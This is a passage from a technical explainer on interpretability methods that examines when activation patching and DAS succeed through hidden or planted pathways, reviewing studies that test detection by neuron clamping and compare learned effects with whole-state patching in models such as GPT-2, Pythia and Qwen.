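unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if the sum of the units' activations is positive and B otherwise. Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. Class B has the states (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. Unit 3 is inactive for all four states.

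The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either B state changes the answer to A, but through different pathways. For (0, 0, 1, 1), it works through unit 1, as a natural A state might. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it works only through unit 3, which no natural state activates.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that an experiment misses. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that unit 3 contributes to a third answer, C. The patched network still answers A in some contexts, but in others it answers C when an unpatched network would not. They call this a dormant behavioral change. Ruling it out would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

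To find out how common divergence is, Grant and colleagues compared patched activations with the natural activations they were supposed to match. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. They tested difference-of-means patching and SAE reconstruction in Llama 3 8B, and DAS in another Llama-based model. In all three cases the distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. These measurements don't establish how much of the divergence was pernicious, and the researchers say they have no general method for telling.

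They reduced this divergence by adding a penalty during DAS training on the distance between each patched activation and a natural one with the intended values. A small penalty did this without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, training on the penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both were more than 99 percent accurate. The directions found with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. The penalty lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it, because a smaller divergence can still activate one.

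### Planting hidden pathways in real models

In a real model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason, so there is nothing to check a detection method against. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two tasks. The model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" in the first task, and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" in the second.

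Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP at the last token, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than u·x ever gets on the benchmark prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes x beyond its usual range along u switches the unit on, and the unit then affects the choice between the two answers. Half of the directions were among those along which x naturally varies most, so an intervention could reach the threshold by overshooting. The rest were directions in which x hardly varies at all.

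One of the four kinds of pathway consisted of new units, another drove a single existing neuron, and a third drove 64 existing neurons. The fourth spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen can label every intervention exactly by running it once with the pathways on and once with them off. If an intervention produces the intended answer only when the pathways are on, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They labeled about 1.4 million interventions this way, including whole-state patches, differences of means at various strengths, and DAS.

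Distance from natural activations was a poor way to identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the local PCA distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Neither measure scored above 0.62 in any setting.

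Liu and Chen suggest that a small push is enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. This is probably partly because the thresholds were set just beyond the natural range. Naturally occurring hidden pathways might be harder to activate. Treating closeness as the warning sign wouldn't help either, because both distances were near chance on the agreement task in the Pythia models. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82.

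### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen's own test examines what happens after the intervention:

1. Run ordinary prompts and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each of the two answers. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1 percent at either end.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its margin, which is the difference between the logits of the two answers.
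3. Run the intervention again, but force every later neuron to stay within the range recorded for that answer. Do this one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the layers before it.
4. Calculate how much of the margin disappears, and divide by the typical margin on ordinary prompts.

The example from Grant and colleagues shows why this works. In class A, unit 3 is always zero and unit 1 ranges from 0 to 0.25. The vector moved one B state through unit 3, so clamping sets that unit back to zero and the answer A is lost. In the other B state, unit 1 is 0.25, which is within its range, so clamping changes nothing. A difference that later layers ignore also scores zero, however large it is.

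For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons out of range, the test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen regard this mainly as a check that the method works as intended. For the newly added units, clamping is almost identical to the operation that defines the labels.

Pathways that keep every neuron within its range are harder to detect, and the AUROC for them fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. To correct unusual combinations of activations, Liu and Chen then tried replacing each layer's activations with the closest point on a local fit to natural ones before clamping. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen. On the pronoun task, the AUROC was still only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, so nobody yet has a reliable test for such pathways.

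### What learned directions find in modified and unmodified models

DAS tends to find hidden pathways when they exist. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained DAS in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway. The planted units supplied more than half of the margin in 81 to 100 percent of its successes. When they prevented DAS from using the model's main directions of variation or the direction it had learned in the original model, it still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of examples, mostly through planted pathways. High DAS accuracy is therefore weak evidence about a model's normal mechanism if an easier pathway is available.

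Penalizing unnatural activations in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model where it was tested. In matched runs on the pronoun task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent, and the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. When DAS couldn't use the genuine directions, the penalty made false successes rarer, but at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still came mainly from planted pathways.

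To test whether interventions use hidden pathways in unmodified models, Liu and Chen counted the successes in which clamping removed more than a typical margin. These made up at most 0.8 percent of successes in any model and task for whole-state patches, differences of means and ordinary DAS. In Pythia 6.9B, restricted DAS often succeeded when they excluded only one main component, but none of its 2,232 successes met the criterion. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded component, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

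Qwen was the exception, with 49 of the 154 successes of restricted DAS on the agreement task meeting the criterion, all of them at the last token. Liu and Chen call these 49 successes candidates, because they can't switch off a pathway they didn't plant, and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only some kinds of pathway. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80 to 94 percent of interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 percent when they didn't. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention.

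### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

Learned directions also score suspiciously high on CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts. Patching one DAS direction typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state from the other input. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask in *Whose Effect Is It?* whether the network or the training objective is responsible for the excess.

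Let Δ be the difference between the two inputs' states, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to each coordinate. Patching along a unit vector d changes the state by (d·Δ)d, so to first order the output changes by

(w·d)(d·Δ)

The effects of a full set of directions at right angles to one another add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

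The first-order formula is exact for the tiny network of Makelov and colleagues, because it is linear. With the inputs 1 and 5, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1), which gives these effects:

| Direction | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 4 |
| Whole state | 4 |

The effect of the illusory direction exactly cancels that of a second direction at right angles to it, and copying the whole state moves both. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 is not the direction with the largest effect. That one lies halfway between the directions of w and Δ, and its effect is

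½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|) ≈ 8.3

A method that maximized the change would choose it and raise the output from 1 to 9.3, compared with 5 for the other input.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the intended answer rises. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of DAS in fourteen models at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. The median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large as that, depending on the model. When they trained DAS from the same starting points to match the effect of replacing the input, the typical result was within 3 percent of the target, so most of the excess came from the cross-entropy objective.

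They also compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 places inside six small models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, copying the whole state had no detectable positive effect, even when they also copied the state at another part of the sentence in the same layer. DAS still changed the output there, but usually by only a few percent as much as replacing the input did.

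Much of the excess depends on later attention patterns. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held those patterns fixed, 58 percent of the excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90 percent of its effect. This is a reason for caution about the low rates Liu and Chen found in unmodified models.

### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Researchers should copy that state both alone and together with another part of the sentence, and use the larger effect as the reference. They should then report the learned effect as a multiple of the reference, with a confidence interval, and attribute any excess to the training objective. If the reference is indistinguishable from zero, the learned effect isn't evidence that the network uses that place. In every case, researchers should also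 repeat the patch with attention held fixed.

The next table shows the results of applying this to Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The first three rows use a movie review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", paired with an input that changes the sentiment. The last row uses a different sentence. An effect of 1 is the effect of replacing the whole input.

| Place | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention fixed |
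|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 has little effect, and almost all of the effect learned by DAS there depends on changes in attention. The DAS column alone makes this state seem more important than the one at "sweet" in layer 8.

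Whole-state patching is a good reference because it requires no training and a real input produces the copied state exactly. But the state may not fit the context it is copied into. In Pythia 410M, copying the states of two words changed the output about 20 percent more than replacing the entire sentence did.

The comparison also measures only the size of an effect. It would miss the illusion in the tiny network, where the illusory direction and the whole state have equal effects. It would also flag an excess for the residual stream direction in GPT-2 that Makelov and colleagues checked and consider faithful, since that direction scored 140.7 percent and the whole state 123.6 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied only patching, and their reference isn't straightforward to extend to steering, because a steering vector made from averages has no single source input and so no obvious whole state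 to copy for comparison.
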